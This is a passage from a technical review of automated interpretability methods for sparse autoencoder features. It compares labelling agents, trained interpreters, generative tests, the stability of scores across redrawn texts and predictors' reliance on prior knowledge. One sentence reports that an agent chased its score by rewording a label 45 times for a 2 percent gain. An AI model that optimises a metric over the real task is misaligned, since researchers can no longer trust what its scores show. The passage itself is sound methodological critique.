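The automated labels do score lower on features that respond to many different tokens, as we would expect if the features limit how high a label can score. But that limit can't explain why the experts scored lower than Delphi on the same features. Even in the last row, the experts are 17 points behind Delphi.

The post's second explanation is that Haiku, the predictor, seems to handle qualified labels poorly. More than 98 percent of a feature's activations are weaker than the top ones and much noisier, and experts who take these weaker activations into account add qualifications to their labels.

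In one example, Delphi labelled a feature "The phrase 'so far'", and the label scored 97.5 percent on detection. The experts' label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 percent. Read literally, both labels cover every passage containing "so far", so the experts' label could do worse only through false alarms on passages that contain one of the other phrases but don't make the feature fire. Those should be rare, so Haiku probably misapplied the experts' label.

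Another expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5 percent on detection, although it had proved accurate when tested by hand. An uninformative label would score about 50 percent. A third label, which described the feature as anticipating a next token related to applications, scored 55 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for Delphi's description of the input. Detection tests how well a label identifies the text that activates a feature, but this label described the token expected to come next.

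The embedding scores also suggest that the predictor is a cause of the experts' lower detection scores. The experts were 27 points behind Delphi on detection but only 1.6 points behind on the embedding test, where no language model has to interpret a label's conditions.

If the experts' labels really were better, their low scores support O'Neill and colleagues' suggestion that prediction is the harder step. But Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the labels by their own criteria and didn't confirm the labels' quality with a second predictor. Paulo and colleagues' experiment also showed that people's labels don't always score badly.

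With Haiku as the predictor, a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both Delphi and the agent. As in best-of-*k* sampling, some of this gain may come from luck or from wording that suits the predictor. The agent also tended to focus on raising its score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times to try to improve the score by 2 percent. It seldom used steering, since labels about a feature's output don't raise detection or fuzzing scores.

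### InterpAgent's refined labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report better results for their system, InterpAgent, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. A language model writes a one-shot label from a feature's top-activating texts, then revises it up to four times. For each version, the system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the subject model.

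The system ranks the versions on each of seven measures and averages the ranks to decide which version is best. The measures include forms of detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding scoring, and a language model's rating of how well the label fits the top texts. Two others compare the feature's activations on the two sets of texts.

| Model | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A refined label ranked first |
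|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because up to four refined labels are compared with a single one-shot label. If all five labels were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a refined label would come first 80 percent of the time. The rate expected by chance may be lower, since refined labels for the same feature resemble one another, and it would be 50 percent if all four always had the same score. The results for Gemini and Claude could therefore reflect a real improvement or mostly the larger number of attempts. With GPT-4o mini, on the layer that supplied 1,500 of its features, the one-shot label came first 39 percent of the time, and no single round of revision came first more than 18 percent of the time. Comparing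 the final label with the best of five one-shot labels would be fairer.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't report the average change on each measure, but they give all the scores for two features. One responds to informal French. Its one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, and the best refined label added the French phrasing.

| Measure | One-shot label | Best refined label |
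|---|---|---|
| Detection (F1) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Surprisal | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Embedding | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Rating by a language model | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Difference in activation, in standard deviations | 0.00 | 2.53 |

Detection was already high, so it had little room to improve. The clearest change is in the last row, where texts based on the one-shot label activated the feature no more than the control texts did, but texts based on the refined label activated it far more. The fuzzing result is hard to interpret because the system marks random tokens in firing texts and counts every "yes" as a success, so a predictor that correctly rejected an irrelevant token would lower the score.

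For the other feature, a label about code and equations ranked first, and the system classified the feature as having several meanings. The one-shot label about medical research ranked above all four refinements, some of which added a reference to Spanish word forms. Refinement took 13 requests per feature instead of one and cost 34 times as much, though still less than a cent with GPT-4o mini.

### Writing texts from the label

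The activation comparison in the last row is a generative test. A language model writes new texts that fit the label instead of predicting how the feature responds to existing ones, and the researcher measures the feature's response to the new texts. Huang and colleagues looked for false alarms in a similar way, and Puri and colleagues' clarity measure uses this approach.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, define generative accuracy as the share of these texts that activate the feature strongly. If the writer produces texts $s_1, \dots, s_N$, and $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on token $t$, it is

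$$\text{generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[\, \max_{t \in s_k} f(t) > \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\max} \right]$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the highest activation among the feature's ten top example texts. If $f_{\max}$ is 20 and seven of ten texts contain a token with an activation above 10, the score is 0.7.

The test needs a writer that understands the label rather than a predictor, and writing a typical example is usually easier than judging a borderline text. The test penalises labels that are too broad but not ones that are too narrow, so "dog" would get a perfect score for a feature that fires on all pets. Checking a label against top-activating texts has the opposite weakness.

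SAGE is an agent that uses this kind of test to improve its labels. GPT-5 writes four candidate labels from the ten texts that most activate a feature, then writes a text to test each label. Depending on how strongly the feature activates on that text, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another text. Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with one-shot labels that GPT-5 wrote through Neuronpedia from the same kind of examples. They tested ten features in each of four layers of three models, and also measured simulation scores. The table gives averages over the four layers.

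| Subject model | Generative accuracy, one-shot | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Simulation, one-shot | Simulation, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Across all 120 features, generative accuracy nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.59, while the simulation score rose from 0.64 to 0.71. So better labels improved prediction, but by less than a better predictor did in Choi and colleagues' work on neurons. Generative accuracy probably overstates SAGE's improvement, because the agent had used nearly the same test to revise its labels.

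One of the features shows how a label can do well in simulation but badly in the generative test. Neuronpedia's label for it described English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". If a writer used the broad label to produce ten sentences, each with a different contraction, only the one with "can't" would activate the feature, so the generative accuracy would be 0.1. In simulation, the test passages come from texts on which the feature fires, so they contain "can't". A predictor with the broad label will still choose the right token unless another contraction is nearby.

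If a new label improves simulation only slightly, the reason may be that the test passages didn't expose the old label's faults, rather than that the predictor was too weak to use the new one. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) reports that automatic labels are often too broad, and proposes testing them on sentences that closely resemble the ones that make the feature fire but don't make it fire themselves.

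More precise labels can be harder to read. SAGE describes one feature as an "m-final subword detector" and adds a ranking of vowel and letter combinations. But the labels from Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent were usually shorter and more readable than Delphi's.

### Interpreters that read a feature's direction

An agent still starts from example texts, and finding them requires running the subject model over a large corpus. A trained interpreter can write a label from only the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder.

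For *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers from Transluce and MIT trained interpreters on features of Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the input vector of one prompt token with the feature's direction and trained the interpreter to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. They tested it on 1,550 new features, using the same trained predictor for every set of labels. The table gives simulation scores out of 100.

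| Source of the labels | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 43.3 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B, all weights updated | 45.1 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B, small set of added weights | 45.6 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 70B | 45.2 |
| Trained Qwen3 8B | 40.6 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 36.4 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 |

The best interpreter scored 2.3 points higher than Neuronpedia's labels, the kind it learned from. This is possible because many of their errors are probably unrelated to the feature's direction, so the interpreter couldn't learn to reproduce them. But the gain is small, and each average has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8.

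The labels matter in this experiment, since copying the label of the most similar feature scores almost 12 points lower than using the best interpreter. But the best three interpreters are within half a point of one another, just as the strongest prompted interpreters were close together in Puri and colleagues' comparison. The predictor may be unable to make use of better labels, or these labels may all lack the same details.

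A larger interpreter didn't help either, because being able to read the direction mattered more than general capability. The 70B model needed an extra step to translate the 8B model's directions into its own internal space. It scored 45.2 when the researchers first trained this translation on ordinary text, and only 39.5 when they started from a random one.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, use Google's Gemma 3 models and add the direction at an intermediate layer, so that only later layers need training. At the chosen positions in a fixed prompt, they change the model's internal vector $h$ to approximately

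$$h' = h + \alpha\, \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets its strength. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as the original. Strengths between 0.1 and 1 worked about equally well, but results were much worse at 0.01.

The training labels also come from Neuronpedia, and a language model first filters out vague or poorly supported ones. To evaluate the new labels, another prompted model judges whether they agree with Neuronpedia's. The best version, the 27B model trained on 48,000 labels, produced labels that agreed for 52.3 percent of 1,000 features that met the training standard and 56.1 percent of 1,000 that met a stricter one. Agreement was 80.5 percent on 200 features with low index numbers, which the SAE's training method prioritises. The same model without training reached 1 to 3 percent.

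Training on only 1,500 labels gave 36 to 74 percent agreement on the three sets. The interpreter also worked on a second SAE for the same layer without further training, so labelling that SAE's features didn't require another search for example texts.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a reference label doesn't guarantee accuracy. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label described lasting, enduring or eternal states, while the trained interpreter wrote "forever". The strongest activation was always on the word "forever", so the new label was more precise. Meng and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could predict activations from the labels, so their results show that labelling from directions is feasible, but not whether labelling or prediction limits the scores.

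### Labels that sound right but activate nothing

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained interpreters to write labels that pass a generative test. They started in much the same way, with feature directions and Neuronpedia's labels. The trained interpreter then wrote six labels for each of several thousand new features. Another model wrote four texts from each label, and the label's score was the feature's highest activation on any of those texts.

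For each feature, they paired the best label with one that scored at least 15 percent lower, choosing the highest-scoring such label where possible. They then trained the interpreter on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The improved interpreter wrote new labels for a second round.

Some labels sounded right, but text written from them did not activate the feature. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one feature in Gemma 2 9B was about "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about buttons in an HTML template, written from this label, had an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's label named the Dart programming language and some of its components. A text written from that label reached 135.5, above the 80.6 that Neuronpedia lists as the feature's maximum.

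GPT-5 described a feature in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to present-tense verbs ending in "-s", such as "checks". But the feature's activation was 0 throughout a sentence beginning "The analyst checks the figures twice". SAEExplainer labelled the same feature as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates", and the activation reached 12.4 on a text with three such titles. "Hates" is a present-tense verb ending in "-s", so GPT-5's label described the word correctly but was far too general.

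Failures of this kind come from labelling rather than prediction, because nobody had to predict an activation and the texts fitted the labels. A better predictor would follow the label about verbs more closely and wrongly expect the feature to fire on "checks".

He and colleagues tested 300 new features in each of six layers, two layers from each of three subject models. They compared SAEExplainer with Neuronpedia's labels by GPT-4o-mini (the default), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. Their generative test used ten texts per label and a threshold of half the maximum activation Neuronpedia lists for the feature.

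They also had three annotators test the labels on 50 features each. For each feature, the annotators saw the label and two texts with similar meanings, and guessed which one activated the feature. The generative accuracy in the table is the average over the six layers.

| Source of the labels | Generative accuracy | Correct choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 23% | 63% |
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 27% | 62% |
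| GPT-5 | 41% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 81% |
| SAEExplainer | 49% | 87% |

SAEExplainer has an advantage in the first column because its training rewarded nearly what that column measures, although the evaluation used a different prompt for writing the texts. Its training may also favour labels that are too narrow. When He and colleagues had the interpreter write ten candidate labels per feature instead of two, generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at identifying the feature's effect on the model's output. They suggest that selecting for high activation narrows a label's meaning.

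The second column doesn't have the same circularity, and it directly tests better labels because the predictors stayed the same. The annotators' accuracy rose from 62 to 87 percent as the labels improved (guessing would give 50), so prediction wasn't the only bottleneck. The choice of silent texts probably contributed to this difference, because a broad label does little to distinguish two texts with similar meanings.

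Changing the interpreter on Neuronpedia from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounts for 19 of the 25 points of improvement and didn't require a new method.

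## How stable the scores are and what else they measure

In many comparisons, the scores of interpreters or predictors differ by less than 0.1. Such a difference means little if repeating the test with other texts changes a feature's score by more than that. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich measured how much scores change when one part of the procedure changes. Rewording a label made little difference to most scores, replacing the interpreter made more, and drawing new texts often made a feature's old score almost useless for predicting its new one.

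### The share of variance that lasts

Suppose we score the same features several times. The scores vary because features differ from one another, and also because each feature's own score changes between repeats. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

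If the variance between features is 0.04 and the variance within a feature is 0.01, the ICC is 0.8. According to *Intraclass correlation*, an introduction to the statistic, the ICC is sensitive to how well items keep their rank order across repeated measurements. Van der Ben and colleagues follow a common convention in which values below 0.5 are poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate and values above 0.75 are good.

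The ICC also depends on how much scores differ between features. If the variance between features were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the ICC would be only 0.5, although the test would be just as precise. For the same reason, *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that a brain-imaging study can raise its ICC by choosing participants who differ more in age.

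### Four changes to the procedure

Van der Ben and colleagues used features from SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. Each experiment aimed for about 250 features per model and changed one thing. To vary the corpus, they took texts from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. To vary the sample, they made five random draws of ten texts from each feature's 100 top-activating ones. To vary the interpreter, they gave the same ten texts to Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini. To vary the wording of the label, they scored the original and three paraphrases on the same test texts. The table gives the ICCs.

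| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Drawn texts | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Interpreter | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

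In simulation and detection, predictions evidently depend on a label's meaning, not its phrasing, as they did when O'Neill and colleagues swapped labels between similar features. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and made the predictions, so the wording may have suited it. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia-160M, the ICCs were still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

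The ICCs for simulation with a new interpreter are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.36 to 0.73 for Pythia-160M and 0.25 to 0.62 for Apertus-8B.

Detection has the higher ICC here, but it is worse at identifying the best features. On Pythia-160M, the reported overlap means that four features ranked in the top ten with both interpreters' labels in simulation, but only one did in detection. Ties probably explain this. The detection test uses yes-or-no answers on ten firing and ten silent texts, so scores move in steps of 0.05. Many features therefore share a score, and which of them make the top ten is partly arbitrary.

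Fuzzing did badly in every row, even when only the wording changed. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in all the experiments, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there were hardly any differences between features for a repeat to reproduce. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a test that uses only texts where the feature fires and has the predictor judge individual tokens. This resembles the early version of fuzzing that EleutherAI found too hard for its predictor. Their advice not to rely on fuzzing alone may therefore not apply to Delphi's current version, where the median score was 0.76.

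### Different corpora, different labels

A low ICC between corpora can reflect a real property of the features, since a feature that responds to legal language will rarely fire on computer code. For one Pythia feature, the label from the Pile described bacterial species in the context of infection, and the label from GitHub described computer viruses. Both labels scored well in simulation, at 0.87 and 0.79, and a broader concept of infection would cover both.

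Specialisation can't explain all the differences between datasets, though. The Pile and C4 both consist largely of general web text, yet the top ten features on one overlapped no more with the top ten on the other than randomly chosen features would.

The labels for one Apertus feature described headings and titles on the Pile, the attribution of statements or beliefs on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub, with simulation scores of 0.68, 0.82 and 0.82. Van der Ben and colleagues present this as a case of stable scores, but the labels have no obvious concept in common, and none of them can describe the feature well in general. Each score shows only that the label fits the feature's behaviour on the corpus it came from.

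### Tokens or whole texts

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes its simulation score as a correlation over tokens, as in OpenAI's experiment. But the prompt printed in the paper lists several texts and has the model give one number from 0 to 10 for each, such as "[3.5, 0.0, 8.2, 1.0]" for four texts. If the researchers used this prompt, the score is a correlation over whole texts. It is then similar to detection with graded answers and doesn't depend on finding the right token within a text.

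The difference affects stability because a handful of texts provides far fewer data points than the hundreds of tokens in them. Suppose that simulation used the same 20 texts as detection. For a true correlation of 0.2, which is about the average in the experiment with redrawn texts, the standard error would be

$$\frac{1 - r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1 - 0.04}{\sqrt{19}} \approx 0.22$$

The scores had a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.35 across Pythia features, so chance alone could produce much of that variation. The low intraclass correlations for simulation may therefore not hold for token-by-token scoring. They are more relevant to tests like O'Neill and colleagues', which also make one prediction per text and use only six texts.

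### Why redrawing the texts changes so much

One Pythia feature had almost the same label in all five draws, and in three of them the label read "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". In those three draws, its simulation scores were 0.73, 0.25 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Because the label was identical, the differences in simulation score must have come from the test texts, the numbers that Gemini Flash gave them, or both.

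Part of the instability affected all features at once. The table gives the average scores for each draw.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

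If each feature's texts came from a separate random choice, these averages should hardly differ. With 239 Pythia features, the standard error of an average is about 0.02, but the simulation averages span 0.65. The draws also rank in the same order for both models, which share neither features nor texts. Something about the draws must have raised or lowered most of the scores together. A shared random seed may have picked the same positions from every feature's sorted list of texts. In that case, if Gemini Flash tended to give higher numbers to texts near the start of its prompt, all the correlations in a draw would shift in the same direction.

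For the draws, van der Ben and colleagues used a one-way version of the ICC, which counts a shared shift as variance within features. *Comparing repeatability metrics for quantitative susceptibility mapping in the head and neck*, a study of repeated medical scans, chose this version because its researchers expected no systematic shift between repeats. Here, the shifts were large enough to limit the ICC to about 0.5 even if every Pythia feature had kept its rank.

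The ranking was unstable too. Removing the shift would raise the ICC from −0.02 to only about 0.12 for Pythia-160M, and from −0.05 to about 0.04 for Apertus-8B, as estimated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

A researcher can make a feature's score more reliable by averaging over several draws. If the errors are independent, the ICC of an average over $k$ draws is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

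Averaging five draws would raise the ICC for detection on Pythia-160M from 0.18 to 0.52, and averaging 14 would raise it to 0.75. Averaging doesn't help for simulation, where the ICC is 0.

Averaging over many features reduces random errors, so a comparison of two interpreters can be reliable even if the scores of individual features are not. But averaging doesn't remove an error that shifts every feature's score in the same way. Comparisons of interpreters or predictors are therefore safest when every combination of interpreter and predictor uses the same test texts.

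### How much the interpreter contributes

Van der Ben and colleagues also measured how much each thing they changed contributed to the variance in scores. For simulation, redrawing the texts accounted for about half of the variance and the corpus for nearly 40 percent. The interpreter accounted for 5 percent, the wording for 4 or 5 percent, and the type of SAE for at most 3 percent. For detection, the interpreter accounted for about 10 percent. A difference in scores between two papers' SAEs may therefore come from the texts each paper used.

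The interpreter's small share of the variation in scores doesn't show that labelling is easy, because the two interpreters, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, are of similar strength. A much weaker interpreter would have produced more variation. The study also can't show whether labelling is harder than prediction, because Gemini Flash made all the predictions.

*C2R* (2026), which presents a training method for SAEs, includes a small test of the missing comparison. It used GPT-5-mini to predict whether features would fire on 15 new texts, then repeated the predictions with GPT-5. The correlation between the two models' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across SAEs. This is close to the ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85 for detection with a new interpreter, but a correlation ignores any overall rise or fall in the scores and so tends to be higher than an ICC. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 also come from the same developer,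 and a weaker predictor might reorder the features more. On this evidence, it is unclear whether the interpreter or the predictor is the larger source of instability.

### What high and low scores go along with

Scores carry some information about the features. Retraining an SAE from a different random start produces a partly different set of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that reappear have higher detection scores than the others and are about 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect score. The labels of reappearing features more often describe how words function in context, while those of the other features often describe letter patterns, capitalisation or punctuation, which may be harder to recognise from a label.

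A high interpretability score doesn't guarantee that a feature fires reliably on its concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures a feature's sensitivity as how reliably it fires on newly generated texts that should activate it. Eight of the features had interpretability scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. Three of those zeros may be due to the generated texts, which began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature. The paper also examined features with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and an interpretability score of at most 0.6. Most looked interpretable on inspection, so their low scores probably came from the label, the predictor or the test.

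### Finding the odd text out

A low score can come from the feature, the label or the predictor. Testing the feature without a label is one way to narrow down the cause. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI designed such a test, called intruder detection, for *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*.

In each question, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to find the intruder, the one on which the feature doesn't fire. The feature fires on the other four with strengths from the same tenth of its activation range, and markers surround the tokens on which it fires. The intruder has about as many markers, placed around random tokens, so the judge can't identify it by counting them. It also comes from texts on which other features fire. The feature's score is the share of correct answers.

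Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges for 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, answering 10 to 20 questions for most features. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. They also gave the test to five language models. The table shows how closely each model's scores followed the human scores across features.

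| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

On a smaller set of questions, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87, so the best models agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. With only about 15 questions per feature, a human score of 65 percent has a standard error of 12 points, which limits how high these correlations can be. People mostly scored higher than Claude, which suggests Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

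The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder only 27 percent of the time. In Paulo and colleagues' detection test, where it was given labels, it did nearly as well as Llama 3.1 70B. The features in the two tests came from different subject models, but the contrast suggests that a small model can apply a concept it would have trouble finding, as do MedGemma's low scores with example texts. Llama 8B's own labels also worked fairly well, but it wrote them from 40 passages, while an intruder question has only four on which the feature fires.

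Removing the label therefore doesn't remove the judging model's influence. It does remove the interpreter's mistakes, so a comparison with label-based scores is informative. On the same 56 features, human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, so how clear a feature is to people accounts for about half of the variance in fuzzing scores (0.69² ≈ 0.48) and a quarter in detection scores (0.50² = 0.25). Fuzzing probably agrees better because it also marks tokens. The remaining variance includes labelling errors, prediction errors and chance, which these correlations can't separate.

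For a single feature, combining tests can be more useful. If people or a strong model easily find the intruder but the feature's label has a low detection score, the feature is probably clear, and the next step is to try another label or another predictor.

### What experts blame for bad labels

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive system that helps experts find out why a feature's label failed. Three interpretability researchers used it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the system shows 20 passages from across the activation range, labels from three interpreters (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), and the labels' fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. The expert then assigns the feature to one of five categories.

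| Diagnosis | Source of the failure | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit the feature | None | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Feature has no coherent pattern | SAE | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | SAE | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Labels miss a pattern in the wording | Interpreter | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss a pattern in the context | Interpreter | 731 | 243 | 590 |

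By this count, interpreters failed on 5 to 9 percent of the features, while about 45 percent had no pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would help more than improving the interpreters' prompts.

The exact numbers are much less certain than the table suggests. Each expert gave a final diagnosis to only about 90 features by hand, and a classifier trained on the expert's decisions diagnosed the rest. Kim and colleagues checked both against 233 features that one of them had diagnosed more slowly with the help of Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own diagnoses reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' only 0.23 to 0.29. Among the features diagnosed by hand, there were two to four times as many features without a pattern as interpreter failures, compared with five to nine times as many in the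 full set. But the system had chosen many of these features because they were ambiguous, so they aren't a representative sample.

None of the five categories covers failures of the predictor. Llama 3.1 70B made all the predictions for fuzzing and detection, and the resulting scores were among the classifiers' inputs. If it misapplied a good label, the low score could have led a classifier to attribute the failure to the SAE or the interpreter. The experts reported paying little attention to the scores, so their diagnoses are less likely to be affected. DECODE therefore provides evidence that features fail more often than interpreters do, but doesn't show how often predictors fail. One way to find out would be to have a second predictor or a person apply the same labels to the same passages.

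A prediction can fail because someone applies an adequate label too literally. In one case, the interpreters' labels for a feature agreed on the concept "missing". An expert found few matches for this concept in the passages and decided that the labels needed revision. On a second look, the expert recognised phrases such as "citation omitted" as other ways of expressing the same idea, and accepted the labels.

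In another case, neither the interpreter nor the predictor made a mistake. One feature fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", for which the SAE has a separate feature. Each feature's label was accurate on its own. But a predictor given the first feature's label would wrongly predict that it fires on "state", and an interpreter shown only passages where that feature fires would have no reason to mention the exception.

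Scores can also make a feature look better explained than it is. Kim and colleagues tried replacing the experts with fixed cut-offs, which counted a feature as well explained if its average score was at least 0.35. This rule accepted 58 percent of the features that had no coherent pattern according to the reference diagnoses. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5, well above the cut-off, so a stricter cut-off would presumably accept fewer of these features.

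### Predictors that already know the answer

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Antonin Poché and colleagues examined how much predictors rely on explanations when predicting a text classifier's output. A language model receives a text, such as a short biography, and predicts which profession the classifier chose. The explanation might list the concepts that the classifier associates with each profession.

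The classifier was wrong on half of the selected texts. A predictor that ignored the classifier and always gave the true answer would therefore score 0.5. Yet with nothing but a description of the task and the names of the classes, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if a predictor matches the classifier on every text the classifier got right, it needs to match at least 40 percent of its errors to score 0.7:

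$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

The predictors and the classifiers evidently tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because some texts are misleading for any reader.

Adding examples or explanations to the prompt changed few answers, and any two versions of the prompt led to the same answer 77 to 90 percent of the time. The clearest case is a set of film reviews, where all four predictors gave the true sentiment more than 90 percent of the time when they had only the class names. They matched the classifier's output for only about half the reviews, because they were labelling the sentiment of each review instead of predicting what the classifier would output.

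The quality of the explanation also made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed only academic words such as "Professor", as evidence against the class. The average score was 0.712 with either set of explanations. Telling the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed with that output, generally lowered the scores.

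Explanations helped more when the task was hard, for example when it involved easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues conclude that the predictors rely mainly on prior knowledge, but they do not claim that the predictors ignore explanations completely. The largest predictor had about 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering, so stronger predictors might behave differently.

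Hiding the class names didn't solve the problem. When the classes were called "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, the best explanation only gave each class's real name. It contained no information about how the classifier works, but the predictor could use it to identify the task.

### How far this applies to SAE features

This shortcut doesn't work when the target is a feature's activation, because the text alone doesn't indicate which feature the researcher is asking about. Accordingly, random labels lowered the scores to about chance in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. It also isn't a flaw here for a label to name the concept, because that is its purpose.

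Weaker shortcuts remain possible. Chen's trained encoder got most of its score from the position of the strongest activation, without any labels. Prompted predictors that see several passages at once may be able to use a different shortcut. In *SAEBench*, four of the 14 passages were chosen because the feature fires on them, so they often have something in common that the random ones lack. A predictor with a vague label could pick out the passages that resemble one another, as a judge does in intruder detection, and the label would get the credit. Using a random label as a control doesn't rule this out, because it directs the predictor towards the wrong concept. Leaving the label blank and asking which passages belong together would be a better control. O'Neill and colleagues rule this shortcut out by presenting the passages in separate requests.

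A predictor could also rely on prior knowledge instead of part of the label. Given "grammatical words in nonstandard uses", it may respond to grammatical words in general, because that concept is more familiar, and ignore the condition. This would fit the low detection scores that Parkhamchuk and Payne found for their experts' carefully qualified labels. One way to check is to remove the qualification from such a label and repeat the test. If the predictions stayed the same, the predictor had not used the qualification, and a better label could not have raised the score.
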